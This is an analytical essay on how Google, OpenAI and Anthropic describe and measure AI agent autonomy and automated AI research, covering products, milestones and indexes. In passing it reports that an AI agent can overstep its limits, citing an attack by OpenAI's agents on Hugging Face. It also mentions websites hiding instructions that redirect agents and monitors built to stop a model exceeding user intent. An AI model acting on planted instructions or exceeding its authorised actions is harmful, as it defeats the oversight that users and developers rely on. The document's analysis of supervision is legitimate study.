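Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, set out the ideas of an "agentic era" and a universal assistant on 11 December 2024, when the company released its first Gemini 2.0 model. In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, he wrote that Google had spent a year developing "more agentic models", which he defined as models that understand more about the user's surroundings, think several steps ahead and "take action on your behalf, with your supervision".

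In Pichai's definition of "agentic", understanding and planning are capabilities, and taking action depends partly on skill and partly on what the developer lets the model use. Only supervision concerns autonomy, which it limits. A model could therefore become more agentic in Pichai's sense, for example by planning better, while its user supervised it just as closely.

Pichai also wrote that Gemini 1.0 was about "organizing and understanding information", while 2.0 was about making it "much more useful". Google's mission has long been to organize information and make it useful, so he was presenting agents as a continuation of the search engine. Organized information, such as a train timetable, is already very useful to people who act on it themselves, so by "useful" Pichai seems to have meant that the system acts on the information. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind,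 told Axios more directly that people want a system that completes tasks as well as giving them information.

A claim that an era has begun is harder to disprove than a claim that AI has reached a level of autonomy, because there is no test for an era. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in December* said that the agentic era "is here". Seventeen months later, Pichai welcomed developers to the "agentic Gemini era". In Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, an interview about the second announcement, Kilpatrick conceded that the agent talk around Gemini 2.0 had been "a little bit early".

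### Three prototypes and their limits

In his part of the 2024 announcement, Hassabis described three experimental systems.

| Prototype | What it did | Limits in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Project Astra | Talked with people about the world around them, using Google Search, Lens and Maps | Up to 10 minutes of memory within a session, plus some earlier conversations; selected testers only |
| Project Mariner | Read web pages and typed, scrolled and clicked in the Chrome browser to complete tasks | Slow and not always accurate; worked only in the active tab; asked for confirmation before purchases |
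| Jules | Took a software problem from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, then planned a fix and carried it out | Experimental; worked under a developer's "direction and supervision" |

Astra improved mostly in capability. It remembered more, spoke more languages and replied about as fast as a person in conversation, but it mainly answered questions. Jules was closer to the agent that repaired the programmer's crashing program, except that Jules made a plan first.

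Mariner scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, which tests whether an agent can complete whole tasks on real websites. That was the best result at the time, but Mariner still failed about one task in six. If failures were independent, it would complete all of five such tasks only about 41% of the time. The score measures Mariner's capability, not its autonomy, which was limited by the active-tab rule and the purchase confirmation.

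In 2024, a school secretary hiring a coach for a class trip could have asked Mariner to find one and watched it click through the hire companies' websites. If it had entered 15 pupils instead of 50, she could have seen the mistake as it happened. It would also have asked her before paying.

Her confirmation also protects against deliberate manipulation. A website can contain hidden instructions for the agent, such as an order to send money elsewhere. Hassabis wrote that Google was training Mariner to prioritize the user's instructions over such text. Higher scores on web tasks don't by themselves make the confirmation unnecessary, because an agent that is better at booking coaches isn't necessarily better at resisting fraud.

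### From prototypes to products

Google began turning the prototypes into products in May 2025 at I/O, its annual developer conference. Pichai (2025) announced in *Google I/O 2025* that Astra's camera and screen sharing were now part of Gemini Live, the feature for talking with Gemini. People were using it to prepare for interviews and train for marathons. The universal assistant prototype thus reached the public as a fairly tool-like product that people consult.

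Google planned to bring Mariner's abilities to Agent Mode in the Gemini app. In Pichai's example, the agent would search for an apartment by finding listings on the property site Zillow, adjusting the filters and scheduling a tour. Mariner had also gained a method called "teach and repeat", in which the user demonstrates a task once and the system learns plans for similar tasks.

By then, Mariner could also work on up to ten tasks at once, according to Google's *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant*. The school secretary can't realistically watch ten browser tabs the way she can watch one. Within about five months, Google had lifted the limit that made Mariner easiest to supervise, though only for subscribers to a $250-a-month plan.

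### An assistant that plans by simulating the world

In *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant*, Hassabis described an AI that understands the user's situation and can plan and act for them "across any device". It would do everyday tasks, handle "mundane admin" and recommend things. Google's "ultimate vision" was to turn the Gemini app into this assistant.

To get there, Hassabis wanted to make Gemini a "world model", which can predict the results of possible actions. A system can use one to plan by comparing the predicted results of several actions and carrying out the one that seems best, without trying the others in the real world. Hassabis cited DeepMind's game-playing agents and Genie 2, which generates 3D worlds that people can explore, as earlier steps in this direction.

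In May 2026 he was still committed to the idea. He told Semafor that AI would almost certainly need to plan "with visuals" as well as in text. That month Google also released Gemini Omni, which Pichai presented as part of a move from predicting text to "simulating reality". At first it generated video, so many people first encountered this research as a tool for making clips.

A robotics demonstration that October was closer to the original plan. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) described a newer Gemini model controlling a four-legged robot that had to step on the pedal of a trash bin and throw away soda cans. The model built a copy of the bin in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, to practice. This is planning by simulation, but the simulation ran in a separate program, whereas Hassabis had wanted the model itself to simulate the world.

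Better prediction could support either more or less autonomy. An assistant that predicts a missed train connection could rebook on its own, or show the traveler what is likely to happen and let her decide. Hassabis didn't say which he preferred, and he didn't repeat Pichai's condition that the user supervise. The Decoder reported that his colleague Oriol Vinyals, then a technical co-lead of Gemini, talked on a company podcast about a shift toward "autonomous agents" and about giving models a "digital body".

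Even so, the word "assistant" implies a person whom the system assists. OpenAI's Organizations level mentions no such person.

### What shipped and what Google dropped

None of the three prototypes became a long-term product under its own name. Google shut Mariner down on 4 May 2026 and moved its technology into other products, including Gemini Agent and AI Mode in Google Search. Thubron's *Project Mariner is dead, but Google's browser-controlling AI plans are not* called the shutdown more of a pivot than a surrender and cited a Wired report that Google had moved staff to a new web agent in March.

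Mariner worked by taking screenshots, finding the buttons and clicking them, which was slow and expensive. The Indian Express's *Google sunsets Project Mariner as AI agent race shifts to OpenClaw-style tools* explained that newer agents, such as the open-source OpenClaw, control a computer through typed commands and make fewer mistakes. This method is probably harder for most people to supervise. The school secretary can follow a cursor on a coach company's website, but she is unlikely to understand a list of commands.

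Two weeks after closing Mariner, Google announced Gemini Spark, a personal agent that runs around the clock on Google's computers. Spark keeps working when the user closes her laptop, according to Google's *Catch up on 12 major I/O 2026 moments*. The user decides whether to turn it on and which apps it can reach, and it is "designed to ask you first" before high-stakes actions such as spending money or sending emails. In *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help*, Google also said it planned to let users create sub-agents and have Spark operate their own browser.

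The school secretary could ask Spark for a coach and go home. Spark would request her approval before emailing a company or paying. She would see the offer it chose, but because she hadn't supervised the search, she might never learn that it had misread the terms of two cheaper ones.

Jules lasted a little longer than Mariner. Google released a public test version in May 2025, and The Decoder's *Google launches AI coding agents Jules and Gemini CLI for GitHub Actions* reported its official launch that August. In November 2026, *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent* (Hale, 2026) reported its closure. Google is merging it into Antigravity, a platform for software agents that it released a year earlier. Metro Libre's *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules* relayed Google's description of the merged product, which can run remote tasks autonomously in the background.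 In 2024, Google had emphasized the developer's supervision of Jules.

Google had already moved another coding agent, Gemini CLI, to Antigravity that May. Lyalin and Mullen (2026) justified the move in *An important update* by saying that programmers now needed several agents that divide the work and communicate with each other.

In *I/O 2026*, Pichai (2026) promised the Gemini 3.5 Pro model for the following month, but in September Google announced that it no longer planned to release it, according to The News International's *How Google Gemini 4 Argon transforms enterprise AI*. By then, Hassabis had handed the daily running of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who also took charge of the Gemini app. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, their messages to staff about the change, Pichai and Hassabis wrote about AGI, science and the app's 950 million monthly users, but not about the universal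 assistant.

Google returned to the idea in October, this time calling the assistant an agent. Hale (2026), in *Google reveals Gemini Agents*, reported on an always-on product for companies that Google called "a single universal agent for work", with its own Gmail account. CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* added that it could run the code it wrote.

### Gemini 4 Argon and long tasks

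Google announced its current flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026. Kavukcuoglu (2026) wrote in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model was for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense". Selected cybersecurity specialists got access first, and wider access followed on 13 October.

Argon can produce up to a million tokens, the units of text that a model handles, in a single run, up from 64,000. Kumari (2026), in *From coding to cyber defence*, explained that this lets the model work through a long job in fewer sessions without losing track of earlier decisions. The token limit is at best a loose indicator of task length, because a model can use many tokens on a short task. Argon scored 77.9% on a test of long software tasks, but only 51.3% on a test of carrying out business processes from start to finish. The second result is more relevant to a universal agent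 for work, and it suggests that someone still needs to check the agent's work.

Google lets Argon work more independently on some internal jobs than on others, much as DeepMind's researchers recommend. StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon* reported that a team of Argon agents found ways to save memory in Google's data centers and applied them autonomously, which freed more than 300 tebibytes. Other Argon agents are helping to translate old code into the programming language Rust, including more than 800,000 lines from the core of an operating system. Google puts these large rewrites through automated and manual audits before using them.

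### Products that wait for a request

Many of Google's products from these years still worked like tools. Pichai praised one of them, NotebookLM, in the same note that announced the agentic era. A user gives it documents, and it produces something from them, such as a spoken summary. Google used it to make an audio version of its December 2024 news. By October 2026, the menu on Google's blog listed "Gemini Notebook", probably NotebookLM renamed, beside the Gemini app.

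Google also presented many other products at its I/O conferences. In 2025 it showed speech translation for video calls, an image generator and suggested email replies. In 2026 it added Ask YouTube, which finds the relevant part of a video, and Google Pics, an image editor that lets people change single objects in a picture. The menu on Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page describes Gemini with the phrase "Build intelligent agents", while the models for images, video and music are for creating things.

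The tool-like products also had far more users. In May 2026, AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, had over 2.5 billion monthly users, while Spark was about to open to US subscribers to Google's top plan. The comparison favors the older product, and Google was already adding background agents to Search. But most people who used Google's AI that spring still used it mainly to get answers to questions.

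### Is supervision meant to last?

DeepMind's researchers treat autonomy as a choice, and for them an excellent system that waits for questions can be the right one. Google's product page for Tasks in Gemini instead presents an agent that acts unprompted as an advance over a chatbot, where the researchers would see two roles suited to different jobs. Google writes there that "standard chatbots wait for a prompt", while Tasks can act proactively and is a "true AI agent". Users can still leave Spark off or keep it out of their email.

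In successive major announcements, Pichai described agents as acting "with your supervision" in 2024, "under your control" in 2025 and "under your direction" in 2026. In ordinary English, each phrase gives the user a weaker role than the last. A supervisor watches the work, a person in control can stop it, and a person who directs it may only give the instructions. But Google uses the words loosely, and in 2026 Pichai also described a new filmmaking agent as "under your control".

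The products are better evidence, and they suggest that Google treated constant supervision by the user as temporary. Mariner started in one visible tab, and Spark works while its user sleeps. Google has taken over some of this supervision from the user. For Argon, it is deploying systems that monitor the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it if it goes beyond what the user intended. These systems could catch problems that a tired person would miss, but they require Google to judge what the user intended.

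The requirement that users approve important actions has lasted longer. In 2024, Mariner needed the user's approval before making a purchase, and Google designed Spark to work the same way in 2026. Hassabis predicted in 2024 that Mariner would quickly become faster and more accurate, but not that it would stop needing approval. Google hasn't promised to keep the requirement either.

Agents are getting more opportunities to spend money. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* that in November 2026, Google stopped charging $19.99 for a Gemini task mode in six countries and let American users pay by card through it and have AI phone businesses for them. Rijo asked whether websites would let the agent finish the job, which neither Google nor the user can decide alone. If websites do, people will get more requests for approval and may start turning those requests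 off, as experienced Claude Code users often do.

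## OpenAI's automated research intern and automated researcher

OpenAI's five levels have no dates. In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki set dates for two narrower goals: an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared that it had met the first goal.

Both goals concern AI research, so a system that did enough of this work could help build its own successor. In its most extreme form, this process would be full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work.

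### What OpenAI promised

The Decoder reported that Pachocki wanted the intern to speed up human scientific research significantly. He described the later automated researcher as a "system capable of autonomously delivering on" larger research projects, according to ARY News' *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman*. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took this to mean that the system would do original research from start to finish.

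Altman thought it more useful to name a system that OpenAI intended to build, and a date for it, than to look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone. That is a good reason to set goals like these, provided that OpenAI also explains how it will recognize the system when it has one.

It is unclear how firmly Altman and Pachocki meant the dates. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), Altman called the September date "plausible". The Information described Pachocki's statement as a "very specific prediction", and OpenAI later called it a goal.

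*OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported in March 2026 that the automated researcher had become the company's "North Star" for the next few years. By then, the goal for the intern also included a task length.

| Date | The intern | The researcher |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | An "intern-level" assistant that speeds up human research | Delivers larger research projects autonomously |
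| March 2026 | An "autonomous" intern for tasks that take a person a few days | A system of many agents |
| September 2026 | Does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some of a few days | Works "under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment |

So OpenAI chose the task length before seeing its results. The other conditions are looser than the word "autonomous" suggested in March, though human interns also work under direction on tasks that others define. OpenAI doesn't seem to have said in advance how often the automated intern had to succeed, on which tasks, with how much help, or who would judge.

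Suppose a researcher suspects that duplicated documents in the training data make a model worse at arithmetic. She could tell the intern to remove the duplicates, train three small models on the cleaned data and three on the original, and compare their scores. A person might need several days for this. An automated researcher would start with a vaguer request, such as to find out why the models are bad at arithmetic, and would have to identify duplicates as a possible cause itself.

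The intern milestone measures whether a system can complete tasks of a certain length, and by definition involves little autonomy. The researcher milestone involves larger projects and gives the system more choice over how to do them, but people could still supervise the system closely or hardly at all.

### The evidence from September

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had graded its own work and that the evidence was mostly about spending. The second criticism is a little unfair, because OpenAI published several kinds of evidence, though they differ greatly in what they can show.

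| Finding | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday | Use | Whether the work was any good |
| Median use above $600 a day | Use, at the prices customers pay | What the results were worth |
| Record number of experiments per active experimenter | Output | Whether the experiments led anywhere |
| Success rates that generally rose from January to July | Success, with or without help | How often the AI classifier that judged them was wrong |
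| Intervention in over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks | Independence | Whether people were correcting mistakes or changing their minds |
| High-level planning a minimal share of what agents wrote | Kind of work | How much influence that small share had |

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 agent-workdays are about 25 hours of agent activity for each day a person works. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautioned against reading the figure as three extra researchers. An agent that spends all night rerunning a broken script adds far more to the total than one that solves the problem in ten minutes. The investor Tunguz (2026) compared the arrangement to a factory that runs around the clock, which seems closer to what OpenAI measured.

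Spending was very uneven, with the heaviest tenth of users spending more than $7,000 a day, over 11 times the median. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

The rise in experiments is better evidence of faster work, but OpenAI's computing power grew over the same period, and experiments need computing power. OpenAI also warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of people's time and become the bottleneck. Suppose that coding and running experiments take 60% of a project, and agents make that part five times faster. The project then takes 40% + 12% = 52% of its former time, so research goes slightly less than twice as fast. Even if agents did that part instantly, research would be only 2.5 times as fast.

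Some of the most convincing evidence is about answering questions. Researchers posted less often in one of the main channels where they seek technical help, and as far as OpenAI knows, they did not move to another human-run channel. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. These changes could be seen without classifying or grading anything. But a researcher who asks an AI why her experiment crashed and then fixes it herself is using the AI as a tool, so this evidence for an automated intern is partly evidence of a very good tool.

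The success rates come closest to testing the milestone. OpenAI had an AI system classify the outcomes of researchers' sessions, grouped by how long a person would have needed for the task, and excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. The longest tasks with a figure in OpenAI's written account would take a person four to eight hours, well short of the "few days" in the definition. Someone intervened at least once in over half of the successful sessions on these tasks.

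An intervention could be as small as a one-sentence correction. If the agent in the arithmetic example started deleting documents that had the same wording but different sums, the researcher might notice and correct it. The task would rightly count as a success with an intervention, although the result would have been useless without her.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a classification of research work from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and measured each category's share in tokens. Plans are usually much shorter than code, so high-level planning would be a small share of the output even if agents did most of the planning. The low share therefore does not by itself show that the agents depend on people. OpenAI separately writes that people still set priorities, judge ideas and results, and decide whether to scale or deploy systems.

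OpenAI's claim is probably true as worded, because the system only has to do some tasks that take a few days, and a person can define them and step in. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, had already told The Information in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. His comparison suggests that the name "intern" was not absurd, although he works for the company that sells the model, and companies also take interns to train future researchers.

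### What changed by November

On 18 November, OpenAI published a second set of measurements that distinguishes more clearly between completing a task and completing it without help. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. A month after OpenAI declared that it had its intern, the agents still failed or needed help on about two out of three tasks that would fill most of a person's working day.

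The average combines very different success rates. Agents working alone succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 35% of assignments to launch one. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, also reports that they successfully answered 72% of technical questions but built only 29% of environments for training and testing models. Monitoring and answering questions leave most decisions with the researcher, while software that other experiments will depend on has to keep working after the agent has finished.

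Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reported that researchers complained that agents lacked "research taste" and produced "AI slop" that needed close review. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reported that seemingly finished work could contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct. If the classifier missed such mistakes, the true success rates are lower than reported.

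OpenAI also asked where the main ideas in its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who worked on pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) credited all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of the same group said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited every idea they named to people.

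The people interviewed may remember their own contributions better than the agent's, or be reluctant to give it credit. Even so, their answers suggest that Codex could contribute to an invention without being very autonomous, because it made suggestions in conversation with someone who then decided what to try.

Staff valued the agents highly in two surveys, though both asked about hypothetical choices. In one small survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. The other surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months.

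By October, agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 workdays per researcher per calendar day, up from 0.5 in May. The October figure can't be compared directly with September's 3.1, which used human workdays as its base.

More use of agents had not yet produced a correspondingly large jump in what OpenAI's models could do. OpenAI's models improved by 16.4 points a year from August 2025 on an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests. Epoch AI estimates that leading models have improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index, and research done this autumn may only show up in next year's models. But if agents had made research several times faster throughout, the difference should be larger.

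### Two questions that agents couldn't answer

The best outside evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The study used the research questions behind two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the papers had not yet been published, the answers were not on the web. An AI agent worked on each question without seeing the paper. The paper's original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed what the agent wrote.

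One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a prediction model was given. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credits for experiments and free access to the web. The agents received no hints about promising approaches.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers. The team intervened three times, to fix a bug in the agent software, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for more readable writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

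The reviewers rated both papers poorly, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which he called a "proof by example" fallacy.

The first agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents began with ideas much like those of the human researchers, tested them on small or artificial data sets, and gave them up too early. AI reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have reconsidered the whole approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

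The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had their own preferred answers. Conference reviewing is also erratic. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. But the scores in this study weren't close to the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex and found nearly all the same failures.

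None of this refutes OpenAI's claim to have an intern. The agents were good at roughly what OpenAI says an intern does, but they failed when they had to decide which evidence would settle the question. The results might have been much better if the researchers had specified the data sets and told each agent when to start again, but then the researchers would have done the difficult part.

The study is more relevant to the March 2028 goal, because delivering a larger project autonomously requires this kind of judgment. GPT-6 Astra and later models may already do better. Kirgis and colleagues also concede that nobody knows how much of the progress in AI depends on open-ended questions. If most of it comes from raising scores that a computer can check, models that are excellent engineers but have poor judgment could still speed it up a great deal.

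### Naam's fifteen minutes

Ramez Naam argues that METR's chart misleads people about real research, and he based the first version of this argument on OpenAI's September data. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that OpenAI's agents finished only 86% of tasks without help when a person would have needed less than 15 minutes. They reached 80% success at a task length of roughly 15 minutes, and their results in July were no better than the average for January to July. In METR's tests, the corresponding length for Claude Mythos Preview was three hours, 12 times as long.

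An agent can fail because a researcher asks for something vague or impossible, even when the task is short. If 14% of requests failed for such reasons, regardless of length, agents would have to succeed at 93% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. In his November article, Naam adjusted for ambiguous and unsolvable requests and for faulty tools, and still got only 16 minutes. He estimated about nine minutes for Google, which had released a similar chart.

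Naam's main point holds at a 50% success rate as well as at 80%, though the gap shrinks from 12 times to about eight. OpenAI's October results suggest a task length of around two hours at 50%, since agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours. METR's figure for Mythos Preview at the same rate is at least 16 hours.

His comparison is less reliable as a measure of progress over time. As agents improve, researchers give them different work. If those tasks are harder, success rates can stay flat even as the agents improve. OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may also explain part of the rise in its November figures. Naam notes that OpenAI changed its methods between the two publications, which makes it even harder to combine the series.

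Naam expects AI to keep improving quickly but estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, which isn't a direct reply to Naam, the blogger thezvi takes the companies' accounts of their internal progress much more seriously. The blogger puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close existed by the end of 2028 unless someone had slowed development.

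Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge by the current level or the rate of change. Agents' unaided success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% in seven months, multiplying the odds by about 3.6. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the success rate would reach about 66% in May 2027 and 87% in December 2027. This extrapolation from two points is crude, and some of the rise may come from changes in delegation. Even at 87%, OpenAI would only have a system that is fairly dependable on one-day tasks, three months before it wants one that can deliver much larger projects.

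### Why build an automated researcher?

OpenAI gives several reasons for automating AI research. Automated research could make advanced AI cheaper, so that more people benefit from it, and could help protect critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents. The reason most relevant to safety is that an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research.

The argument for automating alignment research is fairly strong if other AI research is going to speed up anyway. Human alignment researchers would struggle to keep up with models that change every few weeks, and thousands of automated researchers might help them. The argument is weaker as a reason for OpenAI to build the automated researcher in the first place, because the same system would also speed up the AI research that alignment has to keep pace with.

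Automated researchers may also be worse at alignment than at making models more capable. Researchers can quickly test whether a new training method improves a model's coding, but it is much harder to tell whether a model is honest or has only learned to seem honest in tests. The agents in the NeurIPS experiments failed mainly at this kind of judgment, and an alignment researcher who stops too early and reports that no problem exists could do real harm. But Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look better.

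OpenAI admits it doesn't yet know how to reach full RSI safely and with aligned systems. It warns that alignment and safety may not keep pace and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor, and it says it will slow or stop work it can't make safe enough. It had paused some training after its agents' attack on Hugging Face that summer. Fortune (2026) reported that Pachocki called for a slowdown the same weekend OpenAI announced its automated research intern.

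OpenAI could consistently build a researcher that works under supervision and refuse to go on to full recursive self-improvement, since it treats the two as distinct. In its earlier recommendations on AI progress, OpenAI had asked whether the whole field should slow down as it approached systems capable of improving themselves. But a supervised researcher that can deliver whole projects would do much of the same work as an unsupervised one, differing only in how much of it people chose to check. They would have to keep choosing to check it even as checking took up more and more of the time needed for research.

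In September, OpenAI reported "strong progress" toward its automated researcher and repeated the date of March 2028. In November it added that its reporting "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). No change to the date appeared in news coverage up to late November. As far as is known, OpenAI has not said publicly how large a project the researcher must complete, how often it must succeed, or whether anyone outside the company will check.

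## Anthropic's index of how much AI research Claude leads

Eleven days after OpenAI announced its automated research intern, Anthropic reported that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (R&D). The figure comes from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, a prototype that tracks how much of the work of building new AI systems Claude does. Anthropic presents the index as a way to monitor a risk, whereas OpenAI's intern was a goal. Even so, the index measures autonomy on a scale with full autonomy at the top.

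Anthropic borrowed the scale from Epoch AI, whose classification of research work OpenAI had also used.

### Epoch AI's tasks and ratings

Forecasters often extrapolate from what is easy to measure, such as computing power or METR's time horizons. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed listing what AI researchers do. O\*NET is a US Department of Labor database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. The first task it lists for computer and information research scientists is to analyze problems and find solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost any work at an AI company.

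Epoch AI's own list has over sixty tasks in six phases, which Envisioning names as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. The "run" phase includes monitoring training runs and keeping large computer clusters working and public services reliable. The researchers split a task in two if AI might automate its parts at very different times. They also divided work that requires taste more finely, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe.

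They then rated each task from 0 to 5 for how much current AI automates it. These ratings are the automation levels AL0 to AL5 in Anthropic's index. The table illustrates the levels with the example of an engineer who has to keep a training run healthy over a weekend.

| Level | Epoch AI's description | The training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | AI adds nothing | She watches the charts herself |
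| AL1, marginal | Occasionally convenient, without changing how the work happens or who does it | She asks AI what an error message means |
| AL2, assists | Meaningful speed-ups on parts of the task; the person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script that alerts her when the run goes wrong |
| AL3, collaborates | AI does "large chunks under close human direction"; the person still makes the decisions and combines the pieces | She tells AI to search the logs. It finds a batch of corrupted text, and she decides to restart from an earlier save |
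| AL4, leads | AI completes most of the task "end to end from a high-level ask"; the person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs" | She asks AI to keep the run healthy until Monday. It finds the corrupted text and prepares a restart, which she approves |
| AL5, autonomous | "end to end with little or no human involvement" | AI restarts the run itself, and she may read about it on Monday |

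AL1 and AL2 mainly measure how useful AI is. From AL3 up, the levels combine how much of the task AI does, how detailed its instructions are and how much a person checks. These don't always go together. The engineer could make a high-level request and read every line of the AI's work, or give detailed instructions and never look at the result. The first case sounds like AL4 and the second like AL3, although the second involves less supervision.

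Anthropic seems to describe AL5 more strictly than Epoch AI does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at AL5 could identify a problem, decide what work it required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person. Under Epoch AI's wording, a system could reach AL5 on one narrow task that somebody else chose, such as watching the training run. The stricter description makes it easier for a company to report that none of its work has reached AL5.

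Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and its list a first attempt. It also points out that some tasks may disappear without anyone automating them. AI systems might not need to write each other memos, for example. If AI systems eventually do research in ways that don't resemble human work, a list of human tasks could leave out most of what they do.

### How Anthropic built the index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September, introduced the index alongside measures of how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 model development tasks from a July 2026 sample of work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories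 at several levels of detail, with 378 at the most specific level. Claude then investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

In August, Claude led 26% of the work (AL4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so Claude collaborated on more than 64% without leading it (AL3). In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reported that Claude "collaborates" with staff on about 90% of their work, but that figure includes the work it leads.

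A share of "work" also needs a unit. Suppose a small AI company does three kinds of work in a month:

| Kind of work | Tasks | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 700 | 300 |
| Monitoring training runs | 200 | 100 |
| Deciding what to train next | 100 | 600 |

If AI leads only the bug fixing, it leads a third of the categories, 70% of the tasks and 30% of the hours. News reports on Anthropic's index don't explain which weighting the company used, so the 26% may not be a share of working time. None of these three weightings measures importance, and one good decision about what to train next might matter more than all 700 bug fixes.

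Using AI also changes the mix of work a company does. For this reason, a reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog called the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure. That is too harsh for an index that at least counts specific tasks. But if Claude makes small testing programs quicker to write, staff will ask for many more of them, and the share of work that Claude leads could rise even if people do as much of the other work as before.

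### The share led and the speed gained

Ghaffary described the figure as the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The index doesn't measure speed, though, and a simple calculation shows that the two can differ widely.

Suppose the 26% is a share of the time people would have needed without AI, and Claude makes all of that time vanish. A project of 100 working days still takes 74 days, so it goes 100/74, or about 1.35, times as fast. More generally, if AI does a share p of the work s times faster, then

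speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

AL4 work still needs supervision. If people spend a fifth as long on it as they used to, s is 5 and the speed-up falls to about 1.26.

The 1.35 limit assumes that the index measures time, which is uncertain, and that the project's steps happen one after another. If the work Claude now leads used to happen alongside something slower, removing it might not shorten the project at all. The gain could also exceed the limit if staff used their freed time to speed up the remaining 74%, or if Claude ran useful experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

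The calculation also leaves out the work Claude helps with but doesn't lead. Suppose the work Claude leads takes a fifth as long as before, the 64% at AL3 takes half as long, and the rest doesn't change. The project then takes about 47 days instead of 100, making it 2.1 times as fast. Collaboration saves 32 days, and the work Claude leads saves 21. An index whose headline figure is the AL4 share can therefore miss most of the time saved.

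The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. Anthropic called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, the rule behind the formula above.

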